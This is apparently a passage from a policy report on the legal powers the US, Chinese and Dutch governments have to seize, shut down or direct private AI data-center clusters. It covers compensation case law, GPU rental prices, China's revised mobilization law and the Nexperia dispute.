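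In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that President Truman's power to take the steel mills had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. The draft law and Title II of the Defense Production Act allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes and had rejected the idea. As for the Constitution, Black held that the commander in chief's authority over a theater of war did not extend to labor disputes at home. Earlier presidents' seizures of businesses without a statute did not change the result.

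Some of the other justices were less absolute. Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized seizures, always with limits. He left open whether a president could take property for a short, fixed period that ended automatically unless Congress approved. Justice Tom Clark thought the president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had not prescribed a procedure for it. Four justices, Clark and the three dissenters, therefore accepted that the president had some emergency power to seize property.

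### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*, from the Robert H. Jackson Center, calls the concurrence the "gold standard" for analyzing executive power. The center is not a neutral source, but courts do regularly use Jackson's three-part framework.

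Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has to rely on the office's own constitutional powers, and the result is uncertain. Presidential power is weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with the problem.

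Suppose the cloud company refuses an order for its chips under section 3816, the surviving seizure provision of the military draft law, and the president seizes the cluster. If a court agrees that the law covers data centers, the president is in the strongest position. If it disagrees, the president is probably in the weakest position rather than the middle one, because the seizure ignored conditions that Congress set for seizures of this kind.

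A president who cited no statute would claim the middle position, arguing that Congress has never considered seizing data centers. The company would reply that Congress once had a general requisition law and got rid of it. That reply is strong if the government wants to use the cluster, because the draft law already provides a way to get supplies from an unwilling company. It is weaker if the president wants to stop an immediate danger, such as a model attacking other computers. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), a case about Civil War steamboats, the Supreme Court accepted that officials facing immediate public danger may seize or even destroy private property, and that the government must pay for what it uses. A president who shut down the cluster for a week and asked Congress to decide would also come close to the case Frankfurter left open.

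### Clear authorization and wartime deference

The Supreme Court has recently become less willing to find large powers in vague statutes. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the Act's words "regulate" and "importation". The majority reasoned that Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to authorize them.

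Chief Justice John Roberts went further, joined only by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. He applied the major questions doctrine, under which the president needs clear authorization from Congress for an extraordinary power, and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. He also counted it against Trump that no president had used the Act for tariffs in its half century. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

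No president has used the draft law or the 1917 factory law to take a data center, so a cloud company would certainly cite this decision. The comparison is imperfect because both laws plainly allow seizures, and the doubt is only whether a data center is the kind of property they cover. The stakes are also smaller, since the example cluster cost $8 billion to $10 billion, while the government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. A court might treat the seizure of one cluster as an ordinary question of interpretation and the seizure of every large cloud company as a major question.

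The decision also makes it harder to use the emergency powers act to compel an operator to do government work on a partly foreign-owned cluster. The majority described the Act's verbs, including "direct and compel", as ways to sanction foreign actors or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and requiring an operator to run a Pentagon model in Texas does not seem to do either.

Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents in foreign affairs and war. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let President Ronald Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, as part of the deal that had freed the US embassy hostages, although no statute specifically authorized it. Congress had long tolerated such settlements, and the Court treated that as acceptance. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters in the tariff case, argued that the major questions doctrine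 should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that argument for peacetime tariffs, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, but accepted that Congress may want to give presidents flexibility on national security.

It is therefore hard to predict how the current justices would treat a seizure during a major war. The government would have a better chance than it had with tariffs, but Truman lost his case even though American troops were fighting in Korea.

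### How much would the government owe?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for chips it takes, just as it must pay for land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. A limit on how many raisins they could sell would not automatically have required payment, even if it had cost them just as much.

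This distinction could make shutting down a cluster much cheaper for the government than using it. During the Second World War, the War Production Board closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more important work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A wartime order to switch off the example cluster might likewise require no compensation, as long as officials did not take it over.

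If the government takes a business temporarily, it normally owes rent. In November 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, and it kept the laundry until March 1946. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court approved $70,000 a year, the rent the owners could probably have obtained, plus about $46,000 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The owners had asked for the fall in the property's market value, but the Court pointed out that this method would often give an owner nothing, because property can hold its value while somebody else uses it.

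Each chip in the example cluster is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which makes it close to Nvidia's B200 in speed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rent of $9.52 per chip-hour for the B200 on 28 November. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $952,000 an hour, or about $685 million for a 30-day month (720 hours) and $8.3 billion for a year (8,760 hours).

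Other measures are much lower. Jeong (2026) reported in the Korean news site iNews24 that the trading platform Ornn put the B200 price at $6.75 in early September. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 in November for the newest group of chips, though that group includes some weaker ones.

| Price measure (2026) | Per chip-hour | 100,000 chips for 30 days | 100,000 chips for a year |
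|---|---|---|---|
| B200 implied rent, 28 November (EconoTimes) | $9.52 | $685 million | $8.3 billion |
| B200 on Ornn, early September (Jeong) | $6.75 | $486 million | $5.9 billion |
| Median advertised price of newest chips, November (Sarı) | $5.45 | $392 million | $4.8 billion |

A court would probably not award $8.3 billion for a year's use, since the whole cluster cost about that much. Prices for small, short rentals are a poor guide to what someone would pay for 100,000 chips at once. The best evidence would be the developer's own contract with the cloud company, followed by other leases of similar size.

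Compensation would also depend on the date of the taking. B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November, while prices for two-year contracts rose 14%, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. But in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. If the government's own emergency demand drove prices up, it might not have to pay the increase. The Supreme Court took that approach to a requisitioned tugboat in *United States v. Cors* (1949).

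The government may also have to cover losses if it runs the whole business. A small coal company lost about $36,000 while the government held its mine in 1943. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Court upheld an award of $2,241, mainly the cost of a wage increase that the War Labor Board had required. Four justices reasoned that the government had gone into the mining business and so had to bear the losses, even if the owner would have lost more running the mine itself. But Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, rejected this as a general rule in his concurrence.

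### Lost customers and aging chips

The Omaha laundry had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers for more than three years. The Court held, five to four, that the government had to pay for the temporary loss of this business if the owners could prove that a buyer would have paid for it. A cloud company with a single cluster could make a similar claim. Amazon or Google would find this harder, because either could move the developer to another data center and keep it as a customer.

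Even the small company might recover little beyond rent. The market price of a chip-hour already includes the profit from having a paying customer, so a separate award for the same months would partly pay the company twice. The Court also limited the claim to the customers' value during the government's occupation, so the company would not be compensated for most of its loss if the developer never came back.

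Depreciation raises the same problem. At $100,000 per chip and an assumed life of five years, the cluster would lose about $2 billion in value a year. The company could not add this loss to its claim, because under *Kimball Laundry* rent already covers normal depreciation. Even the lowest annual figure in the table is more than twice that loss. Rents can also rise as chips age. Jeong reported that H100 rents had risen 22% in a month, four years after the chip's release.

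The company could claim separately for unusual damage, such as chips failing because officials ran the cooling badly. If the government kept the chips permanently, it would owe their market value on the day it took them.

### Who would get the money?

The government must compensate whoever holds the interest it takes. If it takes the use of the chips, it pays the cloud company, although the company's lenders might have a claim on the money. If a special purpose vehicle owned the chips and leased them to the cloud company, the two would have to divide the compensation.

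If the government temporarily takes a data center that a cloud company rents, the landlord might have no claim. In June 1942 the government took 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors was renting on a 20-year lease. General Motors still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent for the year, and said that it had spent more than $46,000 on moving and lost over $31,000 in fixtures. A jury awarded it $38,598. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the Supreme Court found the method behind this award inadequate. The government had to pay what a tenant would charge to vacate a working building for a short-term occupant, a price that would reflect moving costs, and also pay for ruined fixtures. Under this rule, the government would compensate the cloud company, which would go on paying the landlord. The landlord would have its own claim if the government took the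 building outright.

The AI developer may lose the most and have the weakest claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the year. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing. A developer that buys computing time is in much the same position.

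The developer could argue that it held a lease, as General Motors did, if its contract gave it exclusive use of particular machines. A termination clause could still defeat its claim. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the Court held that a tenant had given up any claim by agreeing that its lease would end automatically if the government took the property. Separately, the government would probably owe the developer something for using its model, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Nobody knows how a court would calculate the amount.

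Owners can wait years for a final decision. The Supreme Court ruled on the laundry more than six years after the Army took it over, and even then sent the case back for another hearing. The owners earned 6% interest on late payments, but a cloud company with billions of dollars of debt might not survive the delay.

### What could an injunction stop?

A company that wants its cluster back needs an injunction, and to get one it would have to show that the seizure was unlawful. It would sue the official in charge, as the steel companies did, because courts are very reluctant to issue injunctions against a president. If the seizure was lawful and the company could sue for compensation, a low offer from the government would not justify an injunction.

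Frankfurter wrote that a court should also refuse an injunction if money would make up for the harm, or if a commanding public interest outweighs the owner's claim. The steel companies overcame the first obstacle because the government was running entire businesses, and the Court thought the damage might be impossible to measure. The government would argue that money can compensate a cloud company because chips have an hourly price, but the company could reply that its customer relationships and confidential data have no such price. The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend Anthropic's designation suggests that companies that sue during a war may struggle to overcome the public interest obstacle.

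A judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but the steel companies asked for one on 9 April and did not get it. They won an injunction three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended it within hours, and they did not get the mills back until 55 days after the seizure. Running at 40% of its peak speed for 55 days, the example cluster could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 8-bit. Even the lower figure is more than four times the threshold for reporting a model under President Joe Biden's 2023 order. A court could return the machines, but it could not undo a completed training run or be certain that officials had deleted every copy of a model. It could reverse a shutdown more easily, because developers save their progress during training and can usually resume.

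A president who loses in court might also try again under another law. The government had already collected more than $130 billion from the tariffs when the Supreme Court struck them down, and it imposed replacements under a different statute within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A president who lost a case over a seized cluster could return the cluster and, if the Defense Production Act was still in force, send the cloud company a rated order for the same chips.

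## How can the Chinese state direct private computing power?

China has had a general power to requisition civilian equipment since 2010, whereas the United States let its own lapse in 1953. In August 2026, the Chinese legislature revised the law that grants this power, giving more attention to technology and data. But the state often gets what it wants from companies without using formal powers. It controls the main telecom operators, the Communist Party has branches inside private firms, and regulators give companies unpublished instructions.

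### Requisition under the mobilization law

Since 2004 the constitution has let the state expropriate or requisition citizens' private property in the public interest, with compensation, as the law provides. The state keeps expropriated property but normally returns requisitioned property after use. Chinese courts do not strike down statutes, so in practice these powers depend on how ordinary laws regulate them.

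The main law is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. Its first revision has been in force since 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The revised law defines mobilization as converting "economic and social strength into national defense capabilities" and ensuring a rapid transition between peace and war.

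China's National Defense Mobilization Law lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decide on general or partial mobilization when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests are threatened (official text in 人民日报, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). The State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, then carry out the mobilization. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, these two bodies can use the law's measures at once, but they must report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

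"Development interests" is a new ground in this law. Kwiatkowski argues in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that the term is vague enough to cover sanctions and export controls. On that reading, US limits on selling AI chips to China could give Beijing a legal reason to requisition the chips already there.

After a decision to mobilize, governments at county level or above may expropriate and requisition civilian resources if reserves cannot meet the need in time, according to CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*. The draft revision that the legislature published in April, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), sets out the procedure most clearly. Under the draft, a military unit that wants civilian property submits a request to the government, which organizes the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a certificate.

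The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organizations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. If the example cluster were in China, the cloud company's 100,000 AI chips would be equipment, and the landlord's building would be premises. Because the definition covers property that an organization uses but does not own, officials would not have to work out which shell company or lender owned the chips before taking them.

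Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) lists only personal necessities and the property of care institutions, such as orphanages and nursing homes, as exempt from requisition. Kwiatkowski finds no exemption for foreign-owned companies. Under the draft, officials would first give a company that refused or delayed a deadline to comply. After that, they could force it to comply and fine it.

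### What would the owner receive?

The draft requires the government to return requisitioned property promptly after use. If officials have modified it, they must first restore its original function. The owner gets "fair and reasonable" compensation for property that is lost or beyond repair, and for direct economic losses.

Chinese law already allowed expropriation for defense when the legislature added it to the mobilization law in the 2026 revision. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020) required fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic losses from "expropriation or requisition", so a cloud company was in principle exposed to permanent loss of its chips before October. The revision brings the mobilization law into line with the defense law. Several commentators treat expropriation as the most important addition in the final law,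 since the April draft covered only requisition.

It is unclear whether "direct economic losses" would include the rent the cloud company could have earned. At 2026 prices, that rent would be more than twice the example cluster's loss of value over the same period. A Chinese official could argue for compensation closer to the loss of value plus running costs, and the company would have little chance of overturning the decision.

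The owner might also have to pay for some changes to the equipment. Kwiatkowski notes that the revised law drops a sentence from the 2010 version under which the state paid for converting civilian assets to military specifications. At a cluster, conversion might include adding new security systems or a separate network.

### Priority supply and compulsory service

The mobilization law also has a rough equivalent of the US rated order. Once mobilization begins, article 49 requires companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production to put that work first. So if a weapons laboratory were already renting chips from the cloud company, officials could tell the company to serve the laboratory before other customers, without requisitioning anything.

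The articles on data, technology and priority supply do not mention computing power by name. But in 佟's (2026) interview, *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, law professor Li Weihai says the revision extends mobilization to "computing-power scheduling", data support and network protection. The interview appeared in a military newspaper, so it is good evidence of how officials want people to read the law, but it is not binding. The omission of computing power probably matters little for the chips, which are equipment anyway.

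Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* argues that the law treats an AI model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as a "mobilizable asset". The duties to supply technology, data and software are evidence for this reading, but the requisition chapter fits it less well because it deals with facilities, equipment and goods. Officials who wanted the model's files would probably have a better legal argument for ordering the developer to support a military project than for requisitioning the files.

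China can compel engineers to serve, which is a larger difference from US law. The April draft required men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform "national defense service" if called on, exempting groups such as teachers and people too ill to serve. The age limits did not apply to people with special technical skills. Workers would keep receiving pay from their usual employer while serving. The final law also widens the pool of military reservists to include technical specialists who have registered for military service.

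Under Article 60 of the final law, whole sectors, including telecommunications and cybersecurity, have service duties and are expected to train in peacetime. Datenna's list of these sectors does not include cloud computing. But Chinese regulators license commercial data centers and cloud services as telecom businesses, so officials could probably apply the duties to cloud companies.

If the state wanted only to shut the cluster down, it could use a separate chapter on special measures. The draft allowed the State Council and the Central Military Commission to impose controls on telecommunications, information networks and energy supply in an area under mobilization. The final law requires special measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely, according to Datenna. Even so, a Chinese court seems very unlikely to use that requirement to reopen a data center in wartime.

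### Powers that do not need mobilization

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents. Under the law, governments at county level or above, and their departments, may requisition equipment, facilities, premises and vehicles that they urgently need for the response. They must return the property afterward and pay fair and reasonable compensation if its requisition, damage or loss causes the owner harm.

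When the government proposed this revision in 2021, it acknowledged in its explanation that unclear rules had made it easy for officials to infringe the rights of companies and individuals (NPC Observer, *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明*, 2024). In February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the city of Dali in Yunnan province requisitioned a shipment of masks that was passing through on its way to Chongqing. The province ordered Dali to return the masks and punished the officials responsible.

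The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. It lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, even when there is no emergency. They must return the property, pay fees and compensate for damage. Servers are not on the list, so the law is a poor basis for taking 100,000 chips. It would be more useful for making a cloud company disclose who is using its chips or give officers access to a customer's files.

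| Law | When officials can use it | Property they can take | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Mobilization Law, revised 2026 | After a decision to mobilize, or at once in response to a direct threat | Facilities, equipment, premises and other goods | Fair and reasonable compensation |
| National Defense Law, revised 2020 | When mobilization requires it | Equipment, facilities, vehicles, premises and other property | Fair and reasonable compensation for direct losses |
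| Emergency Response Law, revised 2024 | In a disaster, accident, health emergency or public security incident | Equipment, facilities, premises and vehicles | Return, and fair and reasonable compensation |
| National Intelligence Law, 2017 | During intelligence work | Vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings | Return, fees and compensation for damage |

### Control without a legal order

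The central government controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. These companies run most of the long-distance lines between data centers, and each has a large cloud business. The Party appoints their leaders, so an instruction to prioritize a military project would be more like an internal order than a requisition of private property.

Much of China's most advanced AI computing belongs to private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which the state controls less directly. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for a Party organization to operate, and the Party's own rules call for one wherever there are at least three Party members. The organization gives officials a channel into the company, but in a private firm it has no general legal power to overrule the board, and its influence varies a lot between companies.

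State bodies have also bought small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance and gained a seat on its board. A state fund later took a similar stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba. Both subsidiaries deal with media and online content, so the shares are much stronger evidence of the state's ability to influence what these companies publish than of its ability to direct their AI chips.

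The clearest evidence about chips comes from unpublished instructions on buying them. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export controls. Companies still ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information. Officials became firmer that summer. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. In November, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to remove foreign AI chips if they were less than 30% complete.

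These episodes suggest that companies may treat mild guidance as optional but are likely to obey a direct instruction, even an expensive one. An instruction not to buy a chip is also easy to follow and to check. Handing over 100,000 working chips would require a company to move customers, give outsiders access and keep the machines running. There is no public example of Chinese officials demanding such a handover from a private cloud company.

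Informal control would probably be attractive even in a serious crisis. A formal mobilization would alert China's adversaries and frighten investors. A private request to Alibaba would do neither unless it leaked.

### The national computing network

Since 2022, China has been trying to connect its data centers into something like an electricity grid, so that customers can use computing power wherever it is located. It began with a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", for which it chose eight regions as national hubs. The program aimed to put more data centers in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve customers in the east.

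Later plans deal with connecting and scheduling the centers. In December 2023 the government aimed to put more than 60% of the country's new computing power in the hub regions by the end of 2025. In May 2025 the industry ministry called for common standards by 2026 and for "public" computing power to be connected nationwide by 2028. The current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, according to the table of contents in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026).

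The government counted 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) of AI computing power in the country in June 2025, about as much as 800,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The network could have scheduled at most that much at the time, since the count includes centers that are not connected to it. The word "public" also appears to exclude the chips that companies keep for their own products, which a government might want most.

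Scheduling generally starts with data centers reporting which chips they have free. A customer submits a job to a platform, which finds a suitable center and sends the software and data there. This can work well for a job that fits inside one center, such as answering queries or training a small model. Combining distant centers to train one large model is much harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The 2023 plan's target delay between hubs was 20 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the delay between machines in the same building.

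A national scheduling platform could help the state in an emergency by giving officials a current list of data centers and a tested way to send work to them. But a platform built to sell spare capacity does not normally let officials remove a company's existing customers. Officials would need a legal order or an informal instruction to do that.

### Could Beijing act faster than Washington?

Beijing could probably issue a binding order faster than Washington. A US company normally has about three weeks to answer a rated order, and China's mobilization law sets no comparable waiting period for a requisition. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, but the government could start before a meeting because it has the power to act first and report afterward.

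A court is also much less likely to block the order. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out that China's judicial system is not meaningfully independent of the Party. Unlike the US steel companies in 1952, the owner of a Chinese cluster could realistically hope only for better compensation.

China also benefits from collecting information in advance. The revised law makes surveys of "mobilization potential" part of the government's regular statistics, requires officials to keep them up to date and obliges companies to answer truthfully. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing is preparing a legal framework for mobilizing resources* describes a unified digital system for tracking people, factories, transport and other resources. If officials include AI chips in these surveys, they will have the kind of list that Washington lost when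 the 2023 reporting rule ended.

Companies with military production tasks must also store equipment, data and software and hold regular drills. The draft allowed the armed forces to requisition civilian resources for exercises, under separate rules. Such exercises could show the state in peacetime whether an operator's staff knew how to transfer a cluster.

There is less evidence that the system works as its laws intend. China's leaders decided to reform the mobilization system in 2019, but the legislature did not finish rewriting the law until 2026. *China's Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System* (Richter and Wang, 2025) describes an institution that leaders have redirected twice. It gave more priority to economic development from the mid to late 2000s, and has since been trying to return to preparing for war. The Polish think tank OSW, in *Nowelizacja Ustawy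 o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), expects the revision to let the state mobilize technological and digital resources considerably faster, but does not consider it a revolution.

Drones are the closest industrial comparison. China has about 70% of the world's capacity to make them, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that it could meet only 60% of its wartime needs. According to Domino Theory, an article from a Beijing defense think tank attributed most of the gap to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. It warned that resources are only "potential" if the state cannot quickly identify, organize and legally allocate them. This evidence is useful because Chinese analysts have little reason to exaggerate the weakness, except perhaps to argue for more funding. But a drone factory, like the US car plants of 1942, is harder to convert to wartime use than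 a computing cluster.

The shortage of chips is a more serious obstacle to pooling computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that all Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The example cluster would be about a quarter of that, but less than 2% of what the five largest US owners held. The US government could therefore look for one suitable site, while the Chinese government might have to combine chips from many.

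Those sites would contain a mix of chips, because Chinese data centers use both Nvidia processors and domestic ones, especially Huawei's Ascend series, which needs different software. A model that runs on one type may need weeks or months of engineering before it runs well on another, and training a single model on a mixture is inefficient. Government pressure to buy domestic chips may eventually make the stock more uniform, but for now it adds to the mixture.

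In July 2025 Reuters reported that many Chinese data centers were running at about 20 to 30% of capacity, after local governments had supported far more projects than there was demand for. If that applied to even half of the 800,000 H100s' worth of capacity in the official count, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s would have been idle. The state could have used these without displacing any customers or paying much compensation. But many of the centers were idle because they had weak chips, poor networks or operators with little experience of running AI work, so they would have been of limited use for training a large model.

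Local governments could also slow the process, since they helped build many of the centers and have an interest in who uses them. Governments at county level can requisition equipment, so two of them might claim the same machines, just as Dali claimed Chongqing's masks. The revised law is meant to address this by placing the national mobilization committee under the "centralized and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee. 潮州市人民政府's *中华人民共和国国防动员法* reproduces the 2010 version, which had made the State Council and the Central Military Commission joint leaders. Party leaders can overrule a province only after they learn about the dispute.

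The Chinese government would probably be faster than the US government at closing a customer's account, shutting down a site or obtaining part of one large company's cluster, because each of these mainly requires a few executives to obey. But the United States has far more chips in large clusters owned by a few companies, so it might get a usable cluster for a large training run sooner, even if a rated order arrived later than a call from a Chinese ministry.

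## What powers do European and other governments have?

European governments have broad emergency powers over private property but rarely use them on technology companies. The main recent exception came in September 2025, when the Netherlands applied a 1952 law to Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household electronics, not AI chips, but the case is a good test of what happens when a government tries to control a technology company with factories in another country. The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026.

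### The Dutch law of 1952

The Dutch Goods Availability Act is meant to stop important goods from disappearing before a crisis. The original text, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952 ter verzekering van het beschikbaar blijven* (Staatsblad, 1952), lets any minister issue an order about goods if the economics minister agrees. The order can forbid the holder to move, alter or use up the goods without permission, or require the holder to maintain them or change how they are used.

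The Act defines goods to include land, movable property and intangible property. A holder can be an owner or a user. A holder who deliberately disobeys an order faces up to two years in prison. The minister can also send people to carry out the order with the company's equipment, and the company's staff must help them. The state compensates holders for losses that an order causes, and a commission sets the amount if they cannot agree.

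If the example cluster were in the Netherlands, a minister could order the cloud company to keep its 100,000 AI chips in the country, and arguably to run different work on them. The Act might also cover the developer's model, because the government treated Nexperia's know-how and intellectual property as goods it could protect.

The Act originally applied to war, the danger of war and related circumstances. It now requires only that an order be necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. Vincent Karremans, who was economics minister during the Nexperia case, wrote that a serious threat to economic security can count as an emergency and that the emergency only has to be conceivable. His reading appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025), a set of answers to the lower house of parliament.

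The government would more naturally use the Requisition Act to take the chips outright. *Bevoegdhedenschema schaarste algemeen* (ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025), a handbook for crisis officials, places the Goods Availability Act in the preparation phase, before an emergency begins. Under the Requisition Act, a minister can take ownership or use of property, but normally only after a royal decree has activated the power. For land and buildings, the government must also consult the Council of State, its legal adviser. Taking both the chips and the landlord's building would therefore involve two procedures. The government is also supposed to try renting or buying at a reasonable price first.

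Another Dutch law, on distribution, lets the government require a company to produce, repair or deliver goods, a power similar to a US rated order. According to ten Dam and colleagues, the law's emergency provisions had not yet entered into force in 2025.

### The order of 30 September 2025

Chinese investors bought Nexperia in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in 2019. The ministry received its first warnings on 18 September 2025, according to a timeline in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025). Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was reportedly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that he controlled. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites. On 25 September the minister, Karremans, decided in principle to intervene, and he issued the order on 30 September. It was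 the first use of the Goods Availability Act, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

For up to one year, the order let Karremans block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity, know-how or continuity. He set out these terms in a letter to parliament on 14 October (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He did not take ownership, appoint managers or tell the factories what to make. In a letter on 19 November (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he compared the state's role to a supervisor's and rejected reports that the state had taken control of the company. The order was much milder than the US seizures of the world wars, in which officials at least formally took possession.

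The government did not announce the order, which became public on 12 October after Wingtech disclosed it. One small clue had appeared in the official gazette on 1 October, when the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025) named the officials who would supervise compliance with the Act but did not mention Nexperia. A government could probably keep a similar order to a cloud company secret for a while, but only if the company and its owners had no reason to publicize it.

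The United States may have influenced the timing. It had warned the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably end up under US sanctions unless the company replaced Zhang, according to Al Jazeera's *The Netherlands suspends takeover of Nexperia, easing tensions with China* (2025). On 29 September, the day before the order, a new US rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on the US list, which included Wingtech. But Karremans told parliament that no country had instructed him to act and that he had not consulted any.

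### The court went further than the minister

On 1 October, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, to investigate Zhang's conduct. The court suspended him within about a day. On 7 October it appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The court's measures took control away from Wingtech, whereas the minister's order only let the minister veto decisions.

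In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a statement on its February 2026 ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal says that Nexperia's shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding. The court also says that it considered only the company's interests, so the minister's order played no role in its decision.

The government nevertheless benefited from the court's measures. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans explained that the order worked through the head office's authority over its subsidiaries, so the board's cooperation was very important. Suspending Zhang made cooperation more likely, and the state joined the case to support the directors. A government trying to control a cloud company might not find directors willing to take their chief executive to court.

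### China's export ban and the car industry

Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and shipped them to Asia, where other plants cut them into chips, which they then packaged and tested. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

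On 4 October, four days after the order, China required export licenses for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers did not know whether they would get licenses or how long it would take. Some ran out of chips and stopped production, and Al Jazeera reported that Honda and Nissan made fewer cars. It is hard to say whether China was reacting mainly to the minister or to the court, because the court suspended Zhang after the minister's order but before China imposed the license requirement.

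The head office and the Chinese business then began cutting each other off. Within weeks, the head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. John Chang, who runs Nexperia's Chinese business, recalled that its computer systems went offline and it lost access to head-office data (任, 2026, *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*, on the state news site China.org.cn).

The United States and China announced on 1 November that they had agreed that exports would resume, and China began to grant exemptions. On 19 November, Karremans suspended his order as a gesture to China, keeping only the requirement that Nexperia tell the ministry about any transfer of production equipment or know-how between its sites. The court's measures also stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

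### Where the dispute stood at the end of 2026

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found that Nexperia's Chinese operations had by then split from those in Europe and Southeast Asia.

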